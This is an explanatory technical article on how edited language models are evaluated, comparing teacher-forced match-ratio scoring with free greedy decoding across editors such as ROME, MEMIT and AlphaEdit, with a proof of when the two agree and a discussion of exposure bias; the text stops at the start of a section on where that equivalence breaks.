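# Teacher-forced scoring and free decoding in the evaluation of edited language models

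## Editing a fact in a language model and testing the result

A large language model stores facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of these facts are wrong, and others go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that still gives Theresa May a higher probability than Boris Johnson when asked who the British prime minister is. Retraining the whole model to fix one answer costs far too much. Model editing aims to change that answer while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour as it was. A method for doing this is called an editor.

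### Tokens and greedy decoding

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which the model GPT reliably continues with "Seattle". Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.7 and "Tacoma" 0.1, and spreads the remainder over thousands of other tokens. Greedy decoding adds the most probable token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a stop token or the text reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding is convenient in a test because it has no random step, unlike methods that draw the next token at random according to the probabilities.

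Many answers take more than one token. The name "Horacio Coppola" might come out as four: "Hor", "acio", "Copp" and "ola". If $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the tokens of an answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor in the answer's probability is conditional on the earlier answer tokens. In greedy decoding, the model generates those tokens itself, so a wrong first token changes the input to every later step.

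### What an edit request contains

Editing research usually treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and an edit replaces the object. The benchmark QAEdit, which Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built from existing question-answering datasets, has an entry about the photographer Grete Stern:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | To whom was Grete Stern married? | The question for the edit |
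| Edit target | Horacio Coppola | The answer to install (gold target) |
| Subject | Grete Stern | Tells some editors where to act |
| Rephrased prompt | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Test on a new wording |
| Locality prompt | When was the clock tower built in London? | Test on an unrelated fact |
| Locality answer | 1859 | Reference for the unrelated fact |

The first three fields make up the request, and the others are used only for testing. Meng and colleagues point out that their edits work in one direction, so changing the model's answer about Grete Stern's husband does not by itself change its answer about Horacio Coppola's wife. Changing the second answer would take another request.

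### The editors

The edited models are transformers, which pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit treat a weight matrix $W$ in the feed-forward block as a kind of lookup table. An input vector $k$, the key, represents the subject, and the output $Wk = v$, the value, contains the information the model has stored about it. Editing a fact means finding a new matrix that returns a different value for one key and almost the same values for all the others.

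ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), developed by Meng and colleagues, writes one fact into one middle layer. It takes the key from the last token of the subject and uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the gold target probable. A formula then gives the layer's new weight matrix, which returns exactly that value for that key while disturbing other stored associations as little as possible.

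MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, six of them in the model GPT-J. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) locates the main difference from ROME in how strictly the new facts must hold: MEMIT gives up the exact condition for a least-squares fit, and this yields one closed formula for a whole batch. The change to a layer's matrix is

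$$\Delta = R K_1^{T} (C_0 + K_1 K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts, $R$ is the gap between the desired values and the current ones, and $C_0$ summarises the keys of the knowledge to preserve.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) slightly modifies this method by multiplying the weight change $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$ such that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, where $K_0$ holds keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. The edited matrix therefore returns the old values for all of these keys. A further term protects facts introduced by earlier edits. In practice, the old values are preserved only approximately, because the projection also keeps directions in which the preserved keys vary slightly.

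MEND and RLEdit both use trained networks to produce edits. Ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient, the direction in which each weight should move to make the target more probable. In MEND, Mitchell and colleagues train small networks to turn this gradient into a better-targeted weight change, using a collection of example edits and a penalty for disturbing unrelated answers. However, they train the networks on one fixed version of the model, and the model moves further from that version as edits accumulate. In *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that such methods break down at around 100 edits. Their method, RLEdit, uses reinforcement learning to train the update network over whole sequences of edits, with a reward that also depends on how well the model retains the most recent earlier edits.

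FT-M is plain fine-tuning on the gold target, with the question masked so that the training loss covers only the answer tokens. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang et al., 2025) found that model-editing researchers usually run such methods one fact at a time, training on each until the model has memorised it before moving to the next.

GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and add memory. GRACE keeps a codebook of edits and applies an entry to the model's internal vectors when an input is close enough to that entry. WISE keeps edited facts in a side memory alongside the original model's main memory, and a router selects which of the two handles each question.

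UltraEdit (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) needs no trained update network, marked subject or added memory. For each edit, it records a hidden state (the model's internal vector at the answer position) and the gradient there, rescales both using running averages over all edits so far, and solves one least-squares problem for the weight change. The paper reports runs of up to two million edits.

ROME, MEMIT, MEND, RLEdit and FT-M work differently, but all minimize the same loss, $-\log P(y \mid x)$ for gold target $y$. By the product formula above, this loss is a sum over the target's tokens. Each token is predicted from the question and the *correct* tokens before it, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes during the edit.

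### Reliability, generalization and locality

Researchers judge an edit by its reliability, generalization and locality. Reliability, which many papers call efficacy, is the success rate on the question used for the edit. Generalization is the success rate on rewordings of that question. For example, a model edited to answer "Horacio Coppola" to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" should give the same answer when asked who her spouse was. Locality, or specificity, is the extent to which answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

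Locality scores depend heavily on which unrelated questions the tester picks. Meng and colleagues first tested edits to GPT-2 XL on unrelated facts drawn from a very wide pool. The model scored 24.2% before editing and 23.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. They then tested close neighbours of the edited subject, for which the old answer was still true, and counted how often the model gave that answer a higher probability than the new one. This score fell from 78.1% before editing to 40.4% after fine-tuning. The two tests use different scoring rules, so their levels are not comparable, but only the second revealed the damage. A good locality score on randomly drawn questions is therefore weak evidence that an edit did no harm.

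### Single, batch and sequential editing

In single editing, the tester applies one edit to a fresh copy of the original model, asks the test questions, and discards the copy before the next edit. The published figure is an average over thousands of models, each with one changed fact. In batch editing, the editor writes many facts in one operation, as MEMIT does.

Sequential editing, also known as lifelong editing, applies edits one after another to the same model. Li and colleagues write it as

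$$f_{W_t} = \mathrm{ME}(f_{W_{t-1}}, x_t, y_t), \quad t = 1, \dots, n$$

where $\mathrm{ME}$ is the editor, $W_t$ the weights after edit $t$, and $x_t$ and $y_t$ the question and target of that edit. A step may also contain a small batch, so the two settings can mix. After the last step the model has to answer correctly on all $n$ facts, including the first, which every later edit has had a chance to disturb.

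Making successive edits to the same model is a much harder test than making a single edit, and an editor that does well on single edits can fail early in the sequence. In Meng and colleagues' experiments with GPT-J, ROME performed well through 10 successive edits but was already deteriorating at 32. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the edits were made singly or in succession.

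### Two datasets and an open question

Nearly all of this work uses two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is a question-answering dataset, and editing papers commonly use a subset of 10,000 records, each with a fact, a rewording and one unrelated fact. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues released together with ROME, contains 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They chose false statements because earlier benchmarks often tested edits to which the model already assigned a high probability. The targets are short, typically fewer than five tokens in most editing datasets, according to *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

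The targets are short, but how to score them is not obvious. Mitchell and colleagues define success as the gold target being the most probable of all possible answers. For a one-token target, this can be checked from a single list of probabilities. With four tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are more than $10^{18}$ candidate sequences, and nobody checks them all. A published success rate for longer targets must therefore come from a procedure that requires less computation.

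CounterFact's standard score takes very little compute. An edit is successful if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the true one. For example, if an edit replaces "physics" with "medicine", a model that gives "medicine" 2% and "physics" 1% passes, even if it would write some third word.

The MEMIT experiments showed the risk in such shortcuts early. Meng and colleagues used a simple fine-tuning method, for comparison with MEMIT, to write 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J. It scored 99.4% on efficacy, which was measured by comparing probabilities, slightly above MEMIT itself. But when the edited model generated text, a measure of how varied its wording was fell from 622 to 294, and Meng and colleagues described the result as "complete generation failure". They had argued in the same paper that an edited model that just repeats "baseball" should count as a failure.

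That case was extreme, and it showed up in the same paper's fluency measure. More often, an edited model writes fluently but gives the wrong answer, or gives the right answer and then adds something false. Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 38.5% for free answers, where earlier work had reported 96.8%. Both figures are meant to measure how often editing works, which raises the question of what counts as a successful edit.

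## What teacher-forced scoring computes and how it became the default

Most editing papers judge an answer of several tokens one position at a time. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the $m$ tokens of the gold target. At each position the model receives the prompt and all the correct earlier target tokens, and the tester notes which token it ranks first. The score is the share of positions at which that token is the right one:

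$$\mathrm{Acc}(x, y) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\, y_t = \arg\max_{v} P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \right]$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This procedure is called teacher-forced scoring, and the resulting share is called the match ratio. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) and *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) both give this formula. Both average it over all edits, with the original question as $x$ for reliability and a reworded question for generalization.

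The average does not show how the errors are distributed across edits. A reliability of 60% could mean that six edits in ten have every token right and the other four have every token wrong, or that every edit gets two tokens in five wrong.

### One pass through the model

The tester joins the prompt and target into one sequence and runs the model on it once, without generating any text. Each position can attend only to the tokens up to that point, so this one run gives a next-token prediction at every position.

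Each output predicts the next token, so the outputs used for scoring sit one position before the target tokens. With three prompt tokens and two target tokens, the sequence is $x_1, x_2, x_3, y_1, y_2$. The output at $x_3$ predicts $y_1$, and the output at $y_1$ predicts $y_2$. At each of these two positions, the tester compares the most probable token with the target token that follows. The tester ignores the other outputs, which predict either prompt tokens or whatever comes after the answer. The model's guesses never become part of the input, because the tester fixed the whole input before the run.

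### A wrong answer that scores 60%

Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with the question "Who wrote the song 'If I Were a Boy'?" and the gold target "BC Jean and Toby Gad". If each word counts as one token, the scoring goes like this:

| Position | Target tokens the model is given | Model's first choice | Gold token | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Beyoncé | BC | 0 |
| 2 | BC | Jean | Jean | 1 |
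| 3 | BC Jean | is | and | 0 |
| 4 | BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | 1 |
| 5 | BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | 1 |

The edit scores 3/5. In free decoding the same model writes "Beyoncé is the writer", which is wrong from the first word.

Only the first position tests whether the question alone leads the model towards the new answer. By the fifth, the model has been given "BC Jean and Toby" and could complete the name without connecting it to the song. The miss at the third position is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, since "BC Jean is" could begin a partly correct sentence. The match ratio can therefore give too much credit, or too little because of wording.

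Yang and colleagues point out that teacher forcing leaks both the content and the length of the answer. The content leaks because the correct token replaces any mistake before the model predicts the next one. The length leaks because the tester scores exactly $m$ positions, so the model never has to end the answer itself, and anything it would have written afterward doesn't affect the score.

### What an unedited model scores

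If the score measured only the effect of editing, a model that nobody had edited should get close to zero on facts it does not know. On zsRE it gets much more. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, report 36.58% for an unedited Llama-3-8B, and the other two papers also give scores for unedited models:

| Paper | Unedited model | Score on zsRE edit questions |
|---|---|---|
| HiEdit | Llama-3-8B | 36.6% |
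| HiEdit | Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% |
| SUIT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 35.9% |
| SUIT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.4% |
| SUIT | GPT-J | 27.2% |
| KLOD | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0% |
| KLOD | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.5% |

Some of this credit may reflect real knowledge, because some zsRE targets are true, such as the example in *HiEdit* that Donna Reed died of pancreatic cancer. But Park and colleagues found that the unedited models rarely write the annotated answer. Asked which airport China United Airlines is part of, a model may begin by repeating the airline's name, whereas the gold target is "Beijing Nanyuan Airport". Llama 3's answers began with "the" 4,902 times. When Park and colleagues tried to keep only records where the model wrote the annotated answers to both the edit question and the unrelated question, 144 of 19,086 remained. An answer that begins with "the" or the airline's name usually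 fails at the first position, so much of the 35.9% probably comes from later positions, where the model has already been given part of the target.

The corresponding baseline on CounterFact is about 1% for versions of Llama 3 (0.87% in *KLOD* and 1.01% in *HiEdit*). The leak is only one reason for the difference. CounterFact's targets are false, and only 1.3% of those in the sample that Jeong and colleagues used had more than one token, compared with 77.1% on zsRE.

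The baseline also varies between papers. Unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 35.9% in one and 26.0% in another, on the same dataset and by the same formula. Different samples or evaluation code could account for this. A zsRE score therefore means little without the unedited model's score from the same test. After 8,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues measured 16.2% for AlphaEdit, less than half the unedited model's score. Park and colleagues report 34.8% for a fine-tuned Llama 3 after 1,000 edits. This is slightly below the unedited score, so it doesn't show that a third of the edits succeeded. The model also no longer preserved even the first token of its earlier answers to unrelated questions.

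Locality scores have a similar problem. Jeong and colleagues compare the edited model's prediction at each position with the unedited model's, so an unedited model scores 100% by definition. In *HiEdit*, the unedited Llama-3-8B scores 38.6% on zsRE's unrelated questions, which implies that the paper compares predictions with the dataset's answers instead. After 8,000 edits with HiEdit, this score rose to 48.4%. Editing had changed the model's behavior on questions that it should not have affected, perhaps by making short answers like zsRE's more likely, and the change counted as an improvement.

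### How CounterFact's standard score differs

CounterFact's usual comparison of the new answer with the old one also supplies target tokens, because the tester has to feed in each answer to compute its probability. The comparison shows only which of the two is likelier. Wang and colleagues note that the calculation also drops surplus tokens from the longer answer so that the lengths match, which can leave part of a long target untested.

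A token that the model ranks first has beaten every other token in the vocabulary, including the old answer. For one-token targets, teacher-forced scoring is therefore the stricter test. Wang and colleagues applied both to CounterFact edits in Llama-3-8B:

| Editor | New answer more probable than old | Top-ranked token correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.2% | 0.3% |
| ROME | 59.3% | 1.8% |
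| AlphaEdit | 73.1% | 11.6% |
| RLEdit | 66.4% | 27.9% |
| HiEdit | 66.5% | 31.7% |

AlphaEdit comes first on the probability comparison but falls well behind RLEdit and HiEdit when the right token has to rank first. The gap between the two measures is even larger for MEND in *SUIT*. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3, MEND scored 52.7% on the comparison and 0.0% when every target token had to rank first. A score near 50% on the comparison can come from a badly damaged model, because the model is choosing between only two answers.

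Teacher-forced scoring was more demanding than the test used alongside it. Wang and colleagues recommend it for this reason, calling it the "more stringent and accurate assessment".

### From training method to test

Teacher forcing began as a training method. Ronald Williams and David Zipser named it in a 1989 paper on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed each output back in. During training, they replaced the network's own output with the correct one before computing the next step. This helps because most outputs early in training are wrong, and a network that has to continue from them gets little useful guidance. With transformers, teacher forcing also allows all positions to be trained in a single pass. Yang and colleagues object to it only at test time, when the correct answer should not be available.

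For edited models, the test is very close to the training, since the usual editing loss uses the same correct tokens as the match ratio. The reliability question also uses the same prompt as the training.

KLOD is a fine-tuning method that stops raising a target token's probability once it reaches a threshold $\alpha$, and otherwise tries to preserve the model's original predictions. If a token has more than half of the probability, no other token can rank above it, so an edit that reaches a threshold above 0.5 at every target position must have 100% reliability. Jeong and colleagues found that most edits succeeded when $\alpha$ was above 0.5, while reliability was low for values below 0.4. A reliability near 100% therefore mainly shows that the optimisation worked as intended. Generalization is more informative because the prompt is reworded, although the model is still given the earlier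 tokens of the answer.

Yang and colleagues traced how the practice spread through published code. ROME's evaluation script for zsRE adds the target's tokens to the test prompts. IKE, an editor by Zheng and colleagues (2023), leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts worked examples in the prompt. Its code places the target after the examples and the question. EasyEdit, a toolkit for running many editors through one interface, did much the same.

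This choice spread widely because EasyEdit was popular. Researchers who wanted a fair comparison with earlier editors had good reason to use the same code, and in doing so they adopted its scoring rule. Jeong and colleagues, for example, used EasyEdit to run ROME, AlphaEdit, UltraEdit and two fine-tuning methods, and followed its evaluation protocol. EasyEdit's February 2025 version relied on teacher forcing. EasyEdit now also offers the free-decoding evaluation that Yang and colleagues proposed, so users can run both on the same edits.

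Yang and colleagues say later work "inadvertently" inherited the flaw. They name the editing methods PMET and WISE, the paper *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, and HalluEditBench, a benchmark for correcting false statements by language models. The code they reproduce comes from ROME, IKE and EasyEdit, and they give no evidence for their claim about HalluEditBench.

The field has always used some free generation. CounterFact's fluency and consistency measures use text generated by the edited model. In *MQuAKE* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023), edited models answer questions that combine several facts, and RippleEdits (Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether related answers change along with an edited fact. *Long-form Evaluation of Model Editing* (Rosati and colleagues, 2024) evaluates whole passages. But these tests mostly measured an edit's expected consequences or the quality of longer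 text, so papers could add them and still use teacher forcing to measure basic success on the edited question.

### The case for keeping it

Teacher-forced scoring takes less computation than free decoding. Generating a free answer of 32 tokens takes 32 successive prediction steps, whereas the match ratio needs one pass. The difference adds up quickly in experiments like Yang and colleagues' single-edit tests, which used 10,000 records each from zsRE and CounterFact, with several test questions per record and up to six editors on each of three models.

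The score is also deterministic, although greedy decoding is too. The bigger practical advantage is that evaluators don't have to decide where an answer ends or whether a differently worded answer is correct, as they do with free decoding. If a model replies to the airport question with a full sentence containing the right airport, a strict comparison with the gold target will mark it wrong. Using a model judge instead adds cost and can introduce errors.

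Teacher forcing is well suited to some research questions. Jeong and colleagues wanted to know how far editing had shifted a model's whole distribution over next tokens, which requires giving the edited and unedited models the same input. If each continued from its own text, the two would soon be predicting from different sentences, and researchers could learn little about the edit by comparing their distributions. This is a good argument for using teacher forcing as a diagnostic tool, but not for treating the match ratio as a success rate.

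### Recent papers and the all-tokens score

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the method, some more openly than others. In *SUIT*, Park and colleagues define their zsRE score as accuracy "under teacher-forced greedy decoding" and describe their metrics as established practice. SUIT is a locate-and-edit method that follows MEMIT and AlphaEdit but restricts each change to directions relevant to the fact. HiEdit, which learns which layers to change for each fact, uses what Wang and colleagues call top-1 accuracy over all tokens of the target. Their formula conditions only on the question, omitting the earlier target tokens, so a reader could easily take it for a test of freely generated answers. But the unedited model scores 36.6%, close to the 35.9% in *SUIT*, which suggests that they used teacher forcing.

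For CounterFact, Park and colleagues use a stricter rule that they call "generation-based", under which every target token must be the model's first choice. Their formula still supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step, but the name is defensible because an edit passes exactly when greedy decoding would write the target as its first $m$ tokens. The rule does not test what the model writes after those tokens.

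Jeong and colleagues cite the criticism but keep teacher forcing for their main results and add two checks. The first applies the all-tokens rule to multi-token targets after 3,000 edits. On zsRE, Llama 3 edited with KLOD scored 99.85% by the match ratio and 99.61% by the strict rule, which works out to nine failures among 2,313 edits. Qwen2.5 scored 99.90% and 99.57%, so partial credit barely raised KLOD's scores on the edit questions for either model.

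In the second check, the edited Llama 3 wrote free answers to 500 CounterFact questions. Jeong and colleagues cut each answer at the first full stop or line break and required it to match the target, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. KLOD scored 99.6%, close to its 99.7% under teacher forcing on the full set. AlphaEdit fell from 80.3% to 66.6%. Leaked content can hardly explain AlphaEdit's drop, because almost all of these targets are single tokens. The more likely cause is extra text after the correct token, which teacher-forced scoring does not measure.

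The choice of dataset limits this second check, because Jeong and colleagues report no free answers for zsRE, which has the long targets where leaked content matters most. The all-tokens score partly fills this gap for the original questions, but it does not show whether the model would stop after the answer. Jeong and colleagues did not report this score for reworded questions, where KLOD's match ratio on zsRE was about 87%.

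## When the two scores agree and when they differ

Although the all-tokens score is computed with teacher forcing, an edit passes it exactly when the greedy decoding output would begin with the gold target.

### The equivalence and its proof

Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, write the two kinds of prediction side by side. With prompt $x$ and gold target $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the prediction at position $t$ under teacher forcing is

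$$a_t = \arg\max_{v} P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and in free greedy decoding it is

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{v} P(v \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{t-1})$$

The formulas differ only in the earlier answer tokens. Suppose that both tests use the same model, prompt and tokenization, and that one token is always strictly the most probable. Then every forced prediction is right if and only if the first $m$ freely decoded tokens equal the target:

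$$a_t = y_t \text{ for all } t \le m \iff \hat{y}_t = y_t \text{ for all } t \le m$$

For the forward direction, assume every forced prediction is right. At the first position there are no earlier answer tokens, so both tests give the model the same input and $\hat{y}_1 = a_1 = y_1$. Suppose the first $t-1$ free tokens match the first $t-1$ target tokens. The model then has the same input at step $t$ in both tests, so $\hat{y}_t = a_t = y_t$. By induction, the equality holds at every position up to $m$.

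Conversely, suppose the first $m$ freely decoded tokens equal the target. Then at each step the model's own earlier tokens are the gold ones, so the teacher-forced and free-decoding inputs are again the same, and $a_t = \hat{y}_t = y_t$.

The argument also applies to answers that contain an error. If the first error is at position $k$, the two tests produce the same tokens up to and including the wrong token at $k$, and can differ only after it. In the example about "If I Were a Boy", they differ after the first word, "Beyoncé".

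*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines its strict score in two ways. The main text requires every answer token to rank first at its position, while the appendix requires the model to generate exactly the answer's token string. The proof shows that these are the same score, provided the tester cuts the generated answer at the target's length.

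Teacher forcing alone cannot inflate a score that requires every token to be right. When the teacher-forced score is high and the free-decoding score is low, the tester may have given partial credit, stopped the answer at the length of the gold answer, changed the prompt between the tests, or used a different grader for the free test.

### Partial credit and the length of the target

Two hypothetical editors are each tested on 100 targets of five tokens. The first gets four of the five tokens right on every target. The second gets 80 targets wholly right and 20 wholly wrong. Both have a match ratio of 0.80, but the first has an exact match of 0, so its users would never see a correct answer, while the second has an exact match of 0.80.

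These two editors mark the ends of the possible range. Let $r$ be the match ratio and $E$ the share of edits with every token right, for targets of $m$ tokens. Each failed edit has at least one wrong token out of $m$, so the share of wrong tokens, $1 - r$, is at least $(1 - E)/m$. The wholly correct edits alone contribute $E$ to the match ratio, so $E$ cannot exceed $r$. Together:

$$1 - m(1 - r) \;\le\; E \;\le\; r$$

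When the left side is negative, the lower limit is simply zero.

A common shortcut treats errors at different positions as independent. With a per-token accuracy of 0.95, the chance of getting a whole target right is then $0.95^m$:

| Tokens in the target | Lowest possible exact match | Exact match with independent errors | Highest possible exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
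| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

The same formula appears in arguments about long texts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the best-known version to Yann LeCun, who argued in 2023 that the chance of a fully correct output shrinks exponentially with length, as $(1-e)^n$ for $n$ tokens with error rate $e$. The paper calls this bound tight when errors are independent and loose otherwise. The table shows that independence is close to the worst case for short targets and high accuracies.

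Real errors are not independent, partly because some tokens are much easier to predict than others. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model given "Massachusetts" is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Errors are then concentrated at the first token. If a model gets the first of four tokens right in 80% of edits and the other three right every time, its match ratio is 0.95 and its exact match is 0.80, slightly below the 0.81 expected if errors were independent.

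Some edits succeed completely and others fail completely, which raises exact match towards the match ratio. If 95 edits in 100 have every token right and the other five have every token wrong, both scores are 0.95.

Liu and colleagues measured an extreme case on an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions, let the model answer freely, and had a second model, gpt-5-nano, judge whether each reply agreed with the dataset's answer. About 33% did. They then scored both groups with the answer tokens supplied:

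| Model's free reply | Match ratio | Every token right |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the dataset's answer | 40.6% | 0.5% |
| Disagrees | 37.6% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the match ratio here comes from partial credit, which hardly depends on whether the model has learned the fact. The strict score errs in the opposite direction and rejects almost every reply that the judge accepted.

Partial credit adds less to the score when editing succeeds more often, because fewer answers are only partly right. Yang and colleagues compared match ratio with exact match on freely decoded answers cut to the gold length, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. ROME scored 96.7% by match ratio and 90.3% by exact match, and WISE scored 76.5% and 64.6%. GRACE's scores, 99.6% and 90.0%, are harder to explain. If a tenth of its answers failed but only 0.4% of the credit was lost, the targets for the failed answers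 must average more than 20 tokens, far more than a typical short answer. The two scores probably come from different kinds of comparison.

When the target is one token long, the model predicts it from the prompt alone, so teacher forcing and free decoding give the same result if the tester looks only at that token. Match ratio and exact match also agree, because a single token can't be partly correct. Almost all CounterFact targets are one token long. For LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning editor, Jeong and colleagues found 99.8% both under teacher forcing on 3,000 CounterFact edits and for free answers to 500 of them.

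### The known length and the changed prompt

The proof covers only the first $m$ tokens, so a model can pass the all-tokens test with "Horacio Coppola" and then repeat the name until it reaches the length limit. The tester can fix this without giving up teacher forcing by adding the stop token to the gold target as token $m+1$. The proof then applies to the longer target, and an edit passes exactly when the model would write the target and stop. If the protocol accepts several stop tokens, such as a full stop or a line break, the tester checks whether the top-ranked token after the target is one of them, using a prediction the forward pass already computes.

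A strict exact-match test therefore needs no generation. One teacher-forced pass per question gives the same result as greedy decoding with a natural stop. Generation is necessary when the grader should accept other wordings, because nobody can list in advance every correct answer a model might write.

Jung and colleagues applied a long sequence of edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a corrected version of the MQuAKE dataset. AlphaEdit's reliability was 98.6% under teacher forcing and 20.1% in free decoding. They attribute such gaps partly to the effect of a single wrong token on everything the model generates after it.

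Given the bound above, this explanation can account for little of the drop. If 1.4% of target tokens are wrong and targets have at most five tokens, at most 7% of edits contain an error, so at least 93% of free answers to the same prompt would begin with the full target. The free test was also more lenient, since it accepted the target anywhere in the first 16 tokens. But it used a question-and-answer format inside the model's chat template, whereas the edits used bare sentences to complete, such as "jazz was created in the country of". This change of prompt must account for nearly all of the drop.

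In some of their other results, free decoding gives the higher score. On the same dataset with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a revised version of ROME scored 2.6% under teacher forcing and 7.4% in free decoding. When both tests use the same prompt and the free output is limited to the length of the target, the free exact-match score cannot exceed the teacher-forced match ratio. So either the new prompt helped, or the grader found the target later in the answer.

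### Whether errors cascade

Yang and colleagues attribute the effect of free decoding to error propagation, in which one wrong token leads to others. Researchers call the underlying problem exposure bias, meaning that a model trained only on correct text has to continue from its own, possibly flawed, output when it is used.

A cascade of errors doesn't change exact match, because the first wrong token already reduces the score to zero. It can lower the match ratio considerably, though. On a five-token target with a wrong first token, the match ratio can still be 80% under teacher forcing but may be zero under free decoding. Only edits that fail exact match can show this difference, so an editor with 90% exact match cannot lose more than ten points of match ratio this way. In Yang and colleagues' comparison without a task instruction, ROME lost about two points.

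When a judge reads the whole answer, the score depends on whether the model can recover from a bad start. Researchers studying exposure bias have debated whether models can do this since before model editing existed, and their older experiments used models very different from today's.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) gave an early statement of the worry in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They wrote that early mistakes "can be quickly amplified" because they may take the model into states it never encountered in training. To address this, they randomly fed the network either the correct previous token or one of its own at each training step, using its own more often as training went on. On image captions, this raised BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Training only on the network's own tokens lowered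 it to 11.2. The method also improved sentence parsing, but they could not tell whether it had reduced the mismatch between training and generation or just overfitting.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested the worry directly. If a model's own text harms what follows, then replacing that text with human text should improve the continuation, and the improvement should grow with length. One of their measures is the ratio

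$$\text{EB-C}(l) = \frac{\text{distance from the true next-word distribution after } l \text{ words by the model}}{\text{distance from the true next-word distribution after } l \text{ words of real data}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts as well after its own text as after real text. Since the true distribution of human language is unknown, the experiment used a trained 16-layer model in its place and trained a 4-layer model on that model's output. The ratio stayed between about 1.00 and 1.03 for 20 to 60 words of earlier text, with no upward trend. Shuffling the words of the earlier text raised it to almost 1.9, so the measure could detect damage. Human raters also saw little difference, about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the context.

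He and colleagues found that the models they tested could return to reasonable text even after a shuffled beginning, an ability they called self-recovery. But these were small models writing open-ended Wikipedia-style prose, and the measures did not check facts. A continuation can repeat a false claim and still be fluent and consistent.

Some newer work reports that the gap grows. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) trained a multimodal model (one that handles images and text) to imitate a larger one. On 1,000 examples with responses of more than 100 tokens, the model's accumulated error grew faster on its own text than on correct text. This is weaker evidence for a cascade than it sounds, because the errors are summed over positions. Even if the model were worse on its own text by the same small amount at every step, the gap between the sums would widen with every token.

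Arora and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure that largely avoids this problem, and *DistillLens* (2026) uses a modified form of it. The measure subtracts the error expected without exposure bias from the total error on the model's own text, and expresses the excess as a percentage. This percentage stays flat if the handicap is constant and rises only if the handicap grows.

The most relevant evidence for factual answers is in *From Architecture to Output* (2026), which tested one reasoning model and two conventional ones. Replacing a factual claim the model had already made in its answer reduced the share of answers with at least one later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, over 106 cases. Without the replacement, no model corrected itself in any of 111 cases. The later text followed from what the answer already said, since the models lacked the facts in question and the truth of the inserted claim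 made no detectable difference.

The results of He and colleagues and of *From Architecture to Output* are compatible, because a token that differs from the gold token can begin either a correct answer or a false one. Asked about Grete Stern's husband, an edited model might begin with "She" instead of the gold token "Hor" and go on to name Horacio Coppola. Free decoding does no harm here, and a judge would accept the answer. If the model begins with another man's name, the rest of the answer will probably build on that false claim. Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that harmless beginnings are common in unedited models, since the judge accepted a third of the replies and almost none of those matched the gold tokens. None of these studies measured how often edited models recover after departing from the gold tokens.

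### Where the equivalence breaks

The proof assumes greedy decoding, identical inputs and a unique top token. In practice, each of these can fail.

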